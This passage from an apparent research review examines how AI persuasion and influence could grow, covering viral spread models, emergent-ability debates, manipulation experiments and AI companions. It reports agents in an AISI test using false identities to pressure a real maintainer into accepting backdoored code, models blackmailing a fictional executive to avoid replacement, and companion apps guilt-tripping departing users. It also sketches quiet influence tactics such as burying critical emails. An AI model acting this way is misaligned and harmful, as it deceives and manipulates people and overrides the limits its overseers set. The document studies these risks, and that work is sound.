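as long as R stays below 1. Harvard Business Review's *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (2007) gives this formula for advertisements that viewers pass on to their friends. With R = 0.5, a campaign that starts with 10,000 people reaches another 5,000, then 2,500 and so on, for a total of 20,000. With R = 0.9 the total is 100,000, and with R = 0.95 it is 200,000. At R = 1 or above, the formula has no finite answer, and the message spreads until it runs out of people.

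MediaPost quotes the sociologist Duncan Watts as saying of this kind of marketing that "even small increases in R can dramatically increase the number of additional cases". This is true when R is close to 1. Raising R from 0.20 to 0.25 increases the total by less than 7 per cent, whereas raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total.

Most real messages seem to have an R far below 1. Messy Matters' *This Post Won't Go Viral* describes a study of how things spread in six domains, where only 1 to 6 per cent of adoptions were more than one step away from somebody who had adopted independently. Under the formula, the share beyond one step is R², so R would be between about 0.1 and 0.25. Passing the message on would then add between a tenth and a third to the original audience. A persuader that was 10 per cent better at getting people to pass it on would hardly change the total.

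For the formula to hold, R would also have to stay the same from one round to the next. Friends of convinced people tend to know one another, so later rounds reach fewer people who haven't heard the message, and the formula overstates the spread. But R can also rise along the way if people are more willing to join once many others have, as in experiments on tipping points in groups. An AI might increase R by helping each convinced person write to their friends. It could instead contact the friends itself, but that would increase N, and the total would grow in proportion, with no sudden rise. For an operator who can already talk to everybody, spread between people may matter less than it did for advertisers.

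### The same model in a new setting

Influence can also rise while the model stays the same. Suppose that an assistant moves people's opinions by b points when they use it for quick questions and by a points when they use it as a companion. If a share s of users treat it as a companion, the average effect is

s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose an assistant shifts the views of users who treat it as a companion by 8 points, and those of other users by 1 point. If 1 per cent of users treat it as a companion, the average shift is about 1.1 points. The company then adds memory of past conversations and makes the voice version free. If 30 per cent of users now treat the assistant as a companion, the average shift is 3.1 points. Its influence has nearly tripled in the time the changes took to catch on, though testing the model before and after would show no difference.

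This assumes that new companion users react like the old ones. They may not, because people who seek out a companion early may be lonelier or more open to its opinions than those who get one in an update. In that case, the true increase would be smaller. Even so, a small shift in use can affect many people. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. A feature that changed how 1% of them used it would have affected more than 7 million people.

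*Tailored to you* (2026), a study in which people reported daily on their use of AI, found that how close they felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on continued exposure than on personalisation. If closeness does make people easier to persuade, a design that brings users back every evening could matter more than one that tailors each message to them.

Letting an agent do more can have a similar effect. *Odysseys* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 200 long tasks on the web. The model completed 44.5 per cent of them perfectly with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5 per cent with a limit of 200. Success rose smoothly as the limit increased, but an operator who went from 100 steps to 200 at once would have seen a rise of 32 percentage points from the same model. These tasks had nothing to do with persuasion, and at least 14 per cent of them failed for reasons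 that more steps wouldn't have fixed.

A single product launch could also increase influence in several ways at once. If memory doubled the effect of repeated conversations and lower prices doubled the number of users, total influence would quadruple, even though neither change looked dramatic by itself.

### Do abilities themselves appear suddenly?

So far the model's underlying ability has improved gradually or not at all. Researchers have long disputed whether abilities can also appear abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Its examples include three-digit addition and subtraction, where versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and then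 improved sharply. Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3 per cent. At 70 per cent per digit it scores 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it scores 59 per cent. This is the chained-steps formula again, with digits as the steps. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that give partial credit, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large image models, but these models seemed to have them once Schaeffer applied the same harsh scoring.

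Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility in their paper and thought it explained only part of the pattern. All-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress on long answers, but they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label.

Later work supports both sides. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Scores stayed near zero until training compute reached a certain level, then rose sharply. But the researchers could use the smaller models' results to predict the larger models' accuracy at every step except the last. In one group of problems, the last step was simple division, so the researchers suspect that errors had built up in earlier steps.

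*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found jumps that remained even with partial credit. On two multiple-choice exams, it measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer, a score that can rise gradually. Models still improved abruptly once they were good enough at predicting text in general. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of harsh scoring but reports sudden changes on measures taken inside small models.

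Smooth progress can be hard to predict too. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) show in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that a model's multiple-choice score depends on the probability it gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one, and that the probabilities of the wrong answers fluctuate as models grow. The 2026 overview *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

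Harsh scoring is therefore a good explanation for many reported jumps, but probably not for all. It is unlikely to create a false jump in the persuasion experiments, because they use ratings from 0 to 100, which give partial credit. This fits the smooth relation between scale and persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues found for models with the same post-training.

But many of the feared harms are all-or-nothing. The treasurer either moves the savings or doesn't, and resisting 19 of the agent's 20 steps doesn't reduce the loss if the other one works. A jump that disappears when researchers change the metric can still be a real jump in the number of people who lose their money. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies that researchers would have a better chance of predicting such a jump if someone measured the individual steps.

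### Which measures would give warning

For plans with many steps, testers can record how often an agent completes each step and how often it recovers from a failure. An agent that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps would be expected to finish a 100-step plan less than once in 100 tries, so a test of 100 tries would probably record no successes, just before the rate began to climb. The step-by-step record would already show how close the agent was. This method works only if testers can predict the steps, which is harder for an influence campaign than for arithmetic.

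The useful measure for repeated conversations is the total effect after the second, third and fourth session on the same subject, compared with a control group. In the example above, the total after four weekly sessions would be about 30 points if effects add up, and about 23 if each session closes a fifth of the remaining distance. An ordinary persuasion experiment could detect a gap of that size within a month. Learning what a year of daily contact does would take about a year, however, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

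To measure spread between people, researchers could ask participants whom they had talked to afterwards and whether those people had changed their minds. This would show whether R was rising, but errors in the estimate would matter more when R is high. If R is estimated at 0.90 and could be off by 0.05 in either direction, the total could be anywhere from about 7 to 20 times the original group. At 0.20, the same error would hardly change the total.

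A change in how people use the model would show up in the company's own figures, such as how many people come back every day, how long they stay and what they talk about, but not in any test of the model. The company could also try a new feature on a random sample of users and measure its effect on their opinions before releasing it to everyone.

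## AI agents that pursue influence as a goal over weeks

A persuasive chatbot waits for somebody to start a conversation and then argues as well as it can. An agent trying to get a housing association's savings moved into a particular fund would start much earlier. It would have to work out that the treasurer is the person to approach, learn about her, decide what to try first, keep track of what it had told her and notice when an approach wasn't working. Besides arguing, it could do her a favour or get a colleague to recommend the fund. One of the best-documented attempts by an agent to influence a real person happened by accident, in a test of something else.

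### An agent that pressed a real person

In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated company network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected cybersecurity users.

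In the most serious case, an agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

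Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence on a difficult task. AISI also contributed by leaving internet access open and switching off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, but agents sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions.

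It is also unclear whether the agent thought the maintainer was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. When Anthropic replayed the original run from one point onwards, Mythos 5 began the attempt in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). How often an agent resorts to such methods therefore depends a lot on the model, although Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers.

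Anthropic had seen related behaviour in 2025, in tests set in invented companies, where models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Those tests couldn't show whether the pressure would have worked on a real person. The maintainer was a real person, and the pressure failed.

### What each step takes

An agent must first choose whom to approach, and choosing the wrong people can make all its later work useless. The Hacker News reports that the agent in AISI's test noticed a superficial match between the exercise and the name of a public project, and so chose two developers who had nothing to do with the test. Winning them over would not have helped it solve its task. A company whose assistant already talks to five million people has an easier job, because it only has to pick out the few hundred who sit on a board or are undecided, and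 many users mention this themselves.

Agents already gather information quickly, and this one researched the maintainers before approaching them. How much the information helps is less clear. In the 2025 experiments, tailoring arguments to a few survey answers added less than half a point. An agent might gain more from learning who can authorise a transfer, when the board meets and whose advice the treasurer takes. But it also has to judge which findings are relevant, which the agent in AISI's test did badly.

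The agent then needs a plan, and longer plans are more likely to fail because the chances of success at each step multiply. The best-known measure of how much work an agent can do alone is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

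These tasks come mainly from software, where an agent can run its program and see whether it works. Nobody has measured a comparable horizon for influence. It would be hard to compare with software horizons anyway, because winning over a treasurer might take four hours of work spread over three weeks of waiting for replies. The 34 hours in AISI's test don't measure skill either, since the plan rested on a false premise from the start.

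Over three weeks, the agent also has to remember what it has said, especially if some of it was untrue. Today's agents can save notes and read them later. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Both what an agent learns and the mistakes it makes can therefore outlast its run. If an agent wrongly notes that a stranger is part of the test, the next one may have no reason to check. Sinha and colleagues saw a simple version of this problem in their word-counting task.

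Agents can also change their approach when something fails. The one in AISI's test did so repeatedly, and considered taking on a new identity after somebody challenged it. But adapting after a refusal doesn't mean an agent has learned what works on people. If 10 per cent of people answer one opening message and 15 per cent answer another, an agent would need to send each message to nearly 700 people to have a good chance of finding out which is better. Someone selling cheap subscriptions can message that many people, but an agent trying to convince one treasurer can't run such a test, and every clumsy attempt may make her more suspicious.

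Finally, an agent can influence a decision without arguing about it. An assistant that manages the treasurer's inbox could help with her paperwork, introduce her to somebody from the fund, or put a critical email at the bottom of the list. These ordinary office tasks need no special skill at persuasion. If the treasurer never reads the critical email, the agent has less arguing to do, and a transcript of its conversations with her would look harmless. Little evidence exists on how well such methods work on real people, partly because testing the harsher ones would be unethical. The maintainer's refusal is only one case, and the maintainer had the benefit of a public warning. A seven-day experiment with an automated romance scam provides some evidence on what people will do once an AI has gained their trust.

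### DeepMind's test of a hidden goal

An agent's campaign would still include conversations in which it concealed what it wanted. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such conversations in nine studies, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. They randomly assigned about a third of the participants to the control group with the one-sided cards. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer a particular fund. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and with the other half to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone or making things up.

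In the policy studies, the model argued for or against a national policy. Participants could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a civic group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real bonus of about $1 on that split. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask to see a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The civic groups, funds and supplements were all invented, but participants didn't know this when they chose.

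The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started neutral or on the model's side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. They counted people who started on the other side as switching if they crossed the midpoint. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | AI with goal only | AI told to manipulate |
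|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance | Staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
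| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. When it wasn't instructed to manipulate participants, it strengthened fewer health beliefs than the cards did. This may be partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews from other users, whereas the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions. Participants in the health studies also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

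Actions changed less than beliefs. Of the six actions, only signing the petition and staking the bonus differed between the groups by more than chance could easily explain. Staking the bonus also reflects confidence in the split the participant chose, which wasn't always the one the model had argued for. Results also differed between countries, mostly between India and the other two. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act, though their beliefs strengthened less often. A test in one country or on one subject is therefore a poor guide to others.

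The researchers also used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear or guilt. These appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the persuading model had instructions to manipulate and 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in their effect on any of the four policy outcomes. The instructions sometimes helped on other subjects, where the researchers didn't count cues. On health, for example, they raised the share of people who switched sides from 41 to 55 per cent.

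People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people and institutions around them. The model may have turned to guilt when somebody was already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. The counts of these cues are also uncertain, because the language model that labelled them agreed with human labels only 57 per cent of the time on a set of difficult examples. Counting cues can still measure how often a model tries to manipulate people, but a company that relied on the count to identify dangerous agents could miss a very effective one that rarely used these cues.

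King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in Google DeepMind's controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The company already has an exploratory risk threshold for harmful manipulation, and King lists the role of agentic capabilities as a topic for its next studies. In the published studies, researchers chose the participants, the subject and the available actions, so the model only talked with participants.

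### Simulated people as targets

Researchers can avoid the ethical limits by having a model try to manipulate another model. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way in 1,000 invented situations, including emotional support, shopping and career choices. Each model received a hidden objective and talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played a person with particular weaknesses. Another copy of GPT-4o then rated 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, based on the tested model's replies and private reasoning.

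Four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of 150. They were among the most capable models in the test, but GPT-5.4 was about as capable and scored lower, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative. Instructions also affected some models. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores fell by 1.4 points for encouraging dependency and 1.0 for emotional blackmail. GPT-5.4's effect on the simulated user hardly changed with either good or bad instructions.

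The strategies also tended to appear in a certain order, with attempts to define the problem early and emotional pressure towards the end. This could be a sign of planning, but people's arguments often develop this way too, and a model might be imitating them. Four turns are also too few to test whether a plan would last through a week without messages.

Manipulation was very effective in the benchmark. The more manipulative a model was, the less the simulated user kept to its own judgement, with a correlation of −0.89. But in DeepMind's policy studies, a more than threefold increase in manipulative replies made no detectable difference to real people. The two measures aren't the same, but GPT-4o both played the simulated user and scored the conversations, so the correlation may partly reflect its predictions of how people respond. Human annotators also scored 1,680 of the conversations,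 but they could judge only what the models wrote, not how a real person would have reacted. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may lack people's irrationality, changing emotions and ways of resisting.

The target can also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent when the model was told to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent when it wasn't. They think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently, though they could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person was involved. Simulations are useful for comparing models and finding behaviour to investigate further, but they are weak evidence of how much influence an agent would have over people.

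### Can agents get enough practice?

Without good simulations, models get very little practice at influencing people over long periods, which is an important reason to expect slow progress. Developers train them on text, then on tasks and ratings that give quick feedback. A coding agent that finished and checked a task every ten minutes could make more than 50,000 attempts in a year, while an agent that spent three weeks on each person, one after another, could make 17.

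Working on 10,000 people at once would raise that to about 170,000 attempts a year, but the agent would still have to wait three weeks for the first results. Those results would also be hard to learn from. If the treasurer moves the savings after 60 messages, any of them could have made the difference, or she may have acted on her brother's advice. Practising on simulated people would be much faster, but the agent might learn only what works on a language model.

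However, assistants already in use could provide feedback from a huge number of people. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users told it that it had changed their mind, OpenAI would have 70,000 examples after a week, more than the 56,283 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. As Barnes pointed out, a company could also follow the same users over time.

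The type of training data is a problem as well as the number of examples. Training on immediate changes of opinion did little for the commercial models, so far more of that data might not help the best systems much. Most of the feedback companies collect shows whether people liked an answer, came back or kept paying. A model trained on this would learn to please people and keep them talking. That could make them easier to influence later, but it wouldn't teach the model how to get a particular person to make a particular decision.

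Feedback is much better when a company wants an outcome it already records, such as a sale. A shop's assistant could learn from millions of customers which messages tend to precede a purchase a month later, and the shop could test whether those messages cause purchases by varying them at random. A foreign government trying to influence a few dozen officials has no such record and may never find out why one of them changed position.

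Practice might also matter less than this argument assumes. In the contest with expert humans, the AI did better than very experienced canvassers even though its developers had probably not trained it specifically for canvassing, so general ability can evidently replace some practice. But most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying information quickly, which would help little in a campaign that is largely waiting and choosing the right moment. Mythos 5, which was capable enough that Anthropic restricted access to it, still spent 34 hours on people who couldn't have helped it.

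Scarce feedback is therefore a good reason to expect agents to improve slowly at influencing particular officials or executives, where attempts are few and results are hard to interpret. It is a weaker reason in consumer markets, where a company with years of conversations and purchase records could start training its assistant on what users did weeks later. The assistant might then quickly get better at influencing them, even if the underlying model stayed the same size. Because the records are private, outsiders might not notice until the new version was in use.

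## Companions and other lasting relationships with AI

An agent trying to win over a treasurer starts as a stranger to her. Someone who has talked to a companion every evening for a year already knows it, and its provider already has a way to reach them. Whether that makes the person easier to persuade depends on a chain of steps, some of which researchers have tested much better than others.

Replika and Character.ai, two companion apps, each have millions of active users. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, also count a general assistant such as ChatGPT as a companion when somebody treats it as a friend. They cite a 2025 estimate that 52 per cent of American teenagers use companions at least a few times a month.

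### From regular contact to influence

Suppose a man moves to a new city and starts talking to an AI companion in the evenings. After a few weeks he tells it about his divorce. Later he notices that he misses the conversations when he is away, and he begins asking its advice before he lends money or applies for a job. If the companion then tells him that a new housing law would hurt people like him, he may give the claim more weight than he would if a stranger made it. Researchers would describe these steps as repeated contact, self-disclosure, attachment, reliance and openness to influence.

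In the early steps of a relationship, according to social penetration theory, people grow closer by telling each other increasingly personal things, and the closeness leads them to tell more. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, apply this theory of human relationships to AI and add two stages before it. The user first forms an idea of what kind of thing the system is, and then a sense of having a relationship with it, much as television viewers can feel that they know a presenter. Attachment is more specific than closeness. Harvard University's D3 institute lists four signs of it: wanting to stay close to somebody, distress at losing them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world.

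Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 companion users and found that the stages were related, but a survey can't show whether disclosure causes closeness or closeness causes disclosure. They then had 110 of these people chat with a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. People who already have a companion may therefore come to see a new system similarly to that companion within weeks. The study doesn't show how attachment begins in people who have never had one.

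In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at AISI, Gausen suggests that a system could use its rapport with a user, or things it has learned through the relationship, to persuade them more effectively. She also says that influence builds up with repeated exposure. Both claims are plausible, but the trials she presents studied persuasion and relationships separately. Information about users seems easy to get. Gausen reports that in games with 16,000 people, AI systems were better than humans at extracting secrets, even though players had an incentive not to tell an AI anything.

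### A month with warm and cold chatbots

The best test of the early steps is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary how strongly a model invited a social bond while changing as little else as possible. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers used thousands of paired examples, one reply friendly and the other distant, to find a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, that makes the model's replies friendlier when added to its internal state:

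new state = old state + λ × steering vector

They applied this to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At positive settings, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, talked about itself and showed an interest in the user. At negative settings, it was formal and avoided these behaviours. The researchers steered the model rather than giving it written instructions because, in simulations, users could talk an instructed model out of its assigned manner, while the steered model kept to it. A check with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more sociable as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

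In the main trial, 2,026 British adults talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (personal matters or British politics), and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later. The table compares the two positive settings ("warm") with the two negative ones ("cold") in the main trial. All measures run from 0 to 100.

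| Measure | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +5.4 |
| Likeable | +7.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Feels understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Relies on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Sees the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

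Warm models lost much of their advantage over cold ones during the month. People rated them 11 points more engaging after the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19.

By contrast, one measure of attachment rose. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, increased by an average of 1.9 points per week across all versions, and faster with warmer ones. But most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, which may mean that people notice an attachment mainly when something threatens it. Participants' sense that the model understood them declined over the month, so the trial doesn't show a bond that deepened steadily in every respect.

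The researchers also looked for attachment in people's behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44 per cent did. The odds were twice as high as in the single-session trial, which implies a rate of about 28 per cent there. Since the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, some of this gap may reflect differences between the groups.

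Comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 points across all versions, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. People were thus fairly willing to confide even in a cold model, so a provider could learn a lot about its users without making them attached.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower with the warmest version, perhaps because excessive emotion from a machine puts people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.27. If the trend has continued, newer models may already be close to the peak, and making them warmer still would bring little extra attachment.

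Memory mattered surprisingly little in the trial. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, a partly different team, expect AI to create a sense of deeper relationships as it becomes more personalised. People in the trial easily noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it, and made them see it as only slightly more of a friend, by 3 points. However, the model worked from summaries of short, paid conversations, and four weeks of those may be a poor substitute for years of shared history.

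Other design choices may matter less than warmth. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and varied the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They detected no significant effects on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Each of the nine combinations had only about 109 people, so the study could have missed small effects. People who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were more emotionally dependent on it, but the trust and attraction could have caused the dependence or resulted from it.

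### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish the pleasure an experience gives ("liking") from the drive to seek it out again ("wanting"). The two usually go together, because people go back to what they enjoy, but somebody can also keep reaching for their phone while enjoying it less and less. In severe cases, such as gambling addiction, wanting continues even as the activity ruins the person's life.

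Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the AI, and wanting by their sadness when the week's conversations ended. They estimated whether each rose or fell over time for every participant. Both rose for 45 per cent of people and both fell for 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent liked the AI more without wanting it more, and 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less. The researchers treat this last pattern as an early signal of dependency. They would expect one more person to show it for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who had personal conversations with a warm model instead of political conversations with a cold one.

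These categories are fairly crude because they count the direction of a change and ignore its size. Someone whose enjoyment slipped by half a point falls into the same group as someone who came to dislike the conversations. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that fading excitement is also normal in good relationships, but they are more worried here because people did not seem to get much in return. Warm models improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over time. After a month, they had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics.

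For persuasion, wanting matters mainly because it brings people back for more conversations.

### Did anybody change their mind?

Half of the participants in the month-long trial discussed British politics with an AI that always argued in favour of a policy. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after every conversation, but the paper doesn't report the results. Every week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the AI and talked about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues have left these influence tasks for a separate paper.

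The unpublished data could show whether warm models persuade better than cold ones, and whether any advantage grows as people use them for longer. The data may be less useful for studying sustained pressure on a single subject, because participants could choose from 25 political topics. If people followed a warm model's advice more often, they might also be responding to its sycophancy rather than its warmth, since sycophantic behaviour on a standard test rose from 37 to 89 per cent as the researchers moved the model from cold to warm. That test covered a slightly wider range of warmth than the trial did.

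The paper does report one change in belief. After a month with a warm model, people were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious than those with a cold model, although most still thought it was not. A single session had no such effect. Repeated contact can therefore shift a belief that may matter politically, as in Barnes's scenario of companions that turn their users against regulation by seeming afraid of being shut down. But attachment may not have caused the shift, since the warm models claimed to have feelings and hearing this twenty times could have been enough.

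Experiments on warmth and persuasion don't show that affection makes an AI more convincing. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither a warmer manner nor answers tailored to the person's context significantly changed how much people trusted the AI, but people who trusted its competence more shifted their views more. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people who felt more empathy with a fictional charity gave it more money, but this wasn't empathy with the chatbot asking for donations. If competence matters most, a companion that gives good advice about a user's job could be more persuasive than one that says it loves them.

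The weakest part of the argument that AI companions raise persuasion risk is the link between attachment and persuasion. A man may miss his companion badly and still ignore its views on housing law, just as many people ignore the politics of relatives they love. There is little evidence that a lasting relationship with an AI makes people do what it suggests, apart from an experiment on automated romance scams that tested whether people complied with a request after a week of contact.

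### How quickly people grow close to an AI

Some feelings of closeness appear within days. In *How consistent friendlike conversation with AI companions influences our attitudes and perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 52 people chat with an AI for five days as they would with a friend, and compared this with keeping a journal. After the conversations, people saw more empathy in the AI and found it more lifelike. Their general attitudes to AI did not change, and their self-esteem was higher after journaling. In the month-long trial, too, how far people saw the AI as a friend barely changed after the first week.

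Over longer periods, there is no sign of a sudden surge in social use of chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Every four months, they asked how often participants had used chatbots for social purposes, including companionship and advice on life decisions. Between 26 and 30 per cent had done so at any one time, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. If social use leads to more social use, as Kirk and colleagues suspect, the effect was too small or too rare to raise this average significantly.

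The same study found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated afterwards. The second result depended on a single question about isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, only the first result held. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. All answers were self-reported, and only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

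Other research suggests that companions matter most to people with few alternatives. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Replika users. Their Reddit posts increasingly focused on relationships but contained more signs of loneliness and depression than those of comparison groups. The researchers also interviewed 18 active companion users, who often said they had turned to AI after a bereavement or breakup, or when they were lonely.

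Such people may also be easier to influence, because they have fewer friends to tell them when the companion is wrong. Still, a chatbot doesn't seem to replace human company easily. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had students message either a chatbot designed to be supportive or a randomly chosen first-year student for two weeks. The chatbot did not bring the same psychological benefits as the student.

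### Appeals to stay

Some companion apps already use emotional pressure for commercial purposes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined how six apps responded when users said goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had a GPT model play the user for four messages and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people sorted the 1,200 replies by hand.

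When users said goodbye, some replies from AI companions hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, and others implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Some pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that more than 37 per cent of the farewells met with at least one manipulative tactic. People who received such messages stayed longer and wrote more, in some cases up to 14 times as much after the goodbye.

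That multiple starts from a low base, because people who have said goodbye normally write very little. If somebody would otherwise have sent half a message on average, 14 times as much is seven messages. Staying for another few minutes is also a much smaller concession than changing a vote or moving savings. But the results do show that emotional appeals from a companion can change what people do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), the summary of a later talk, calls the moment of leaving "commercially exploitable".

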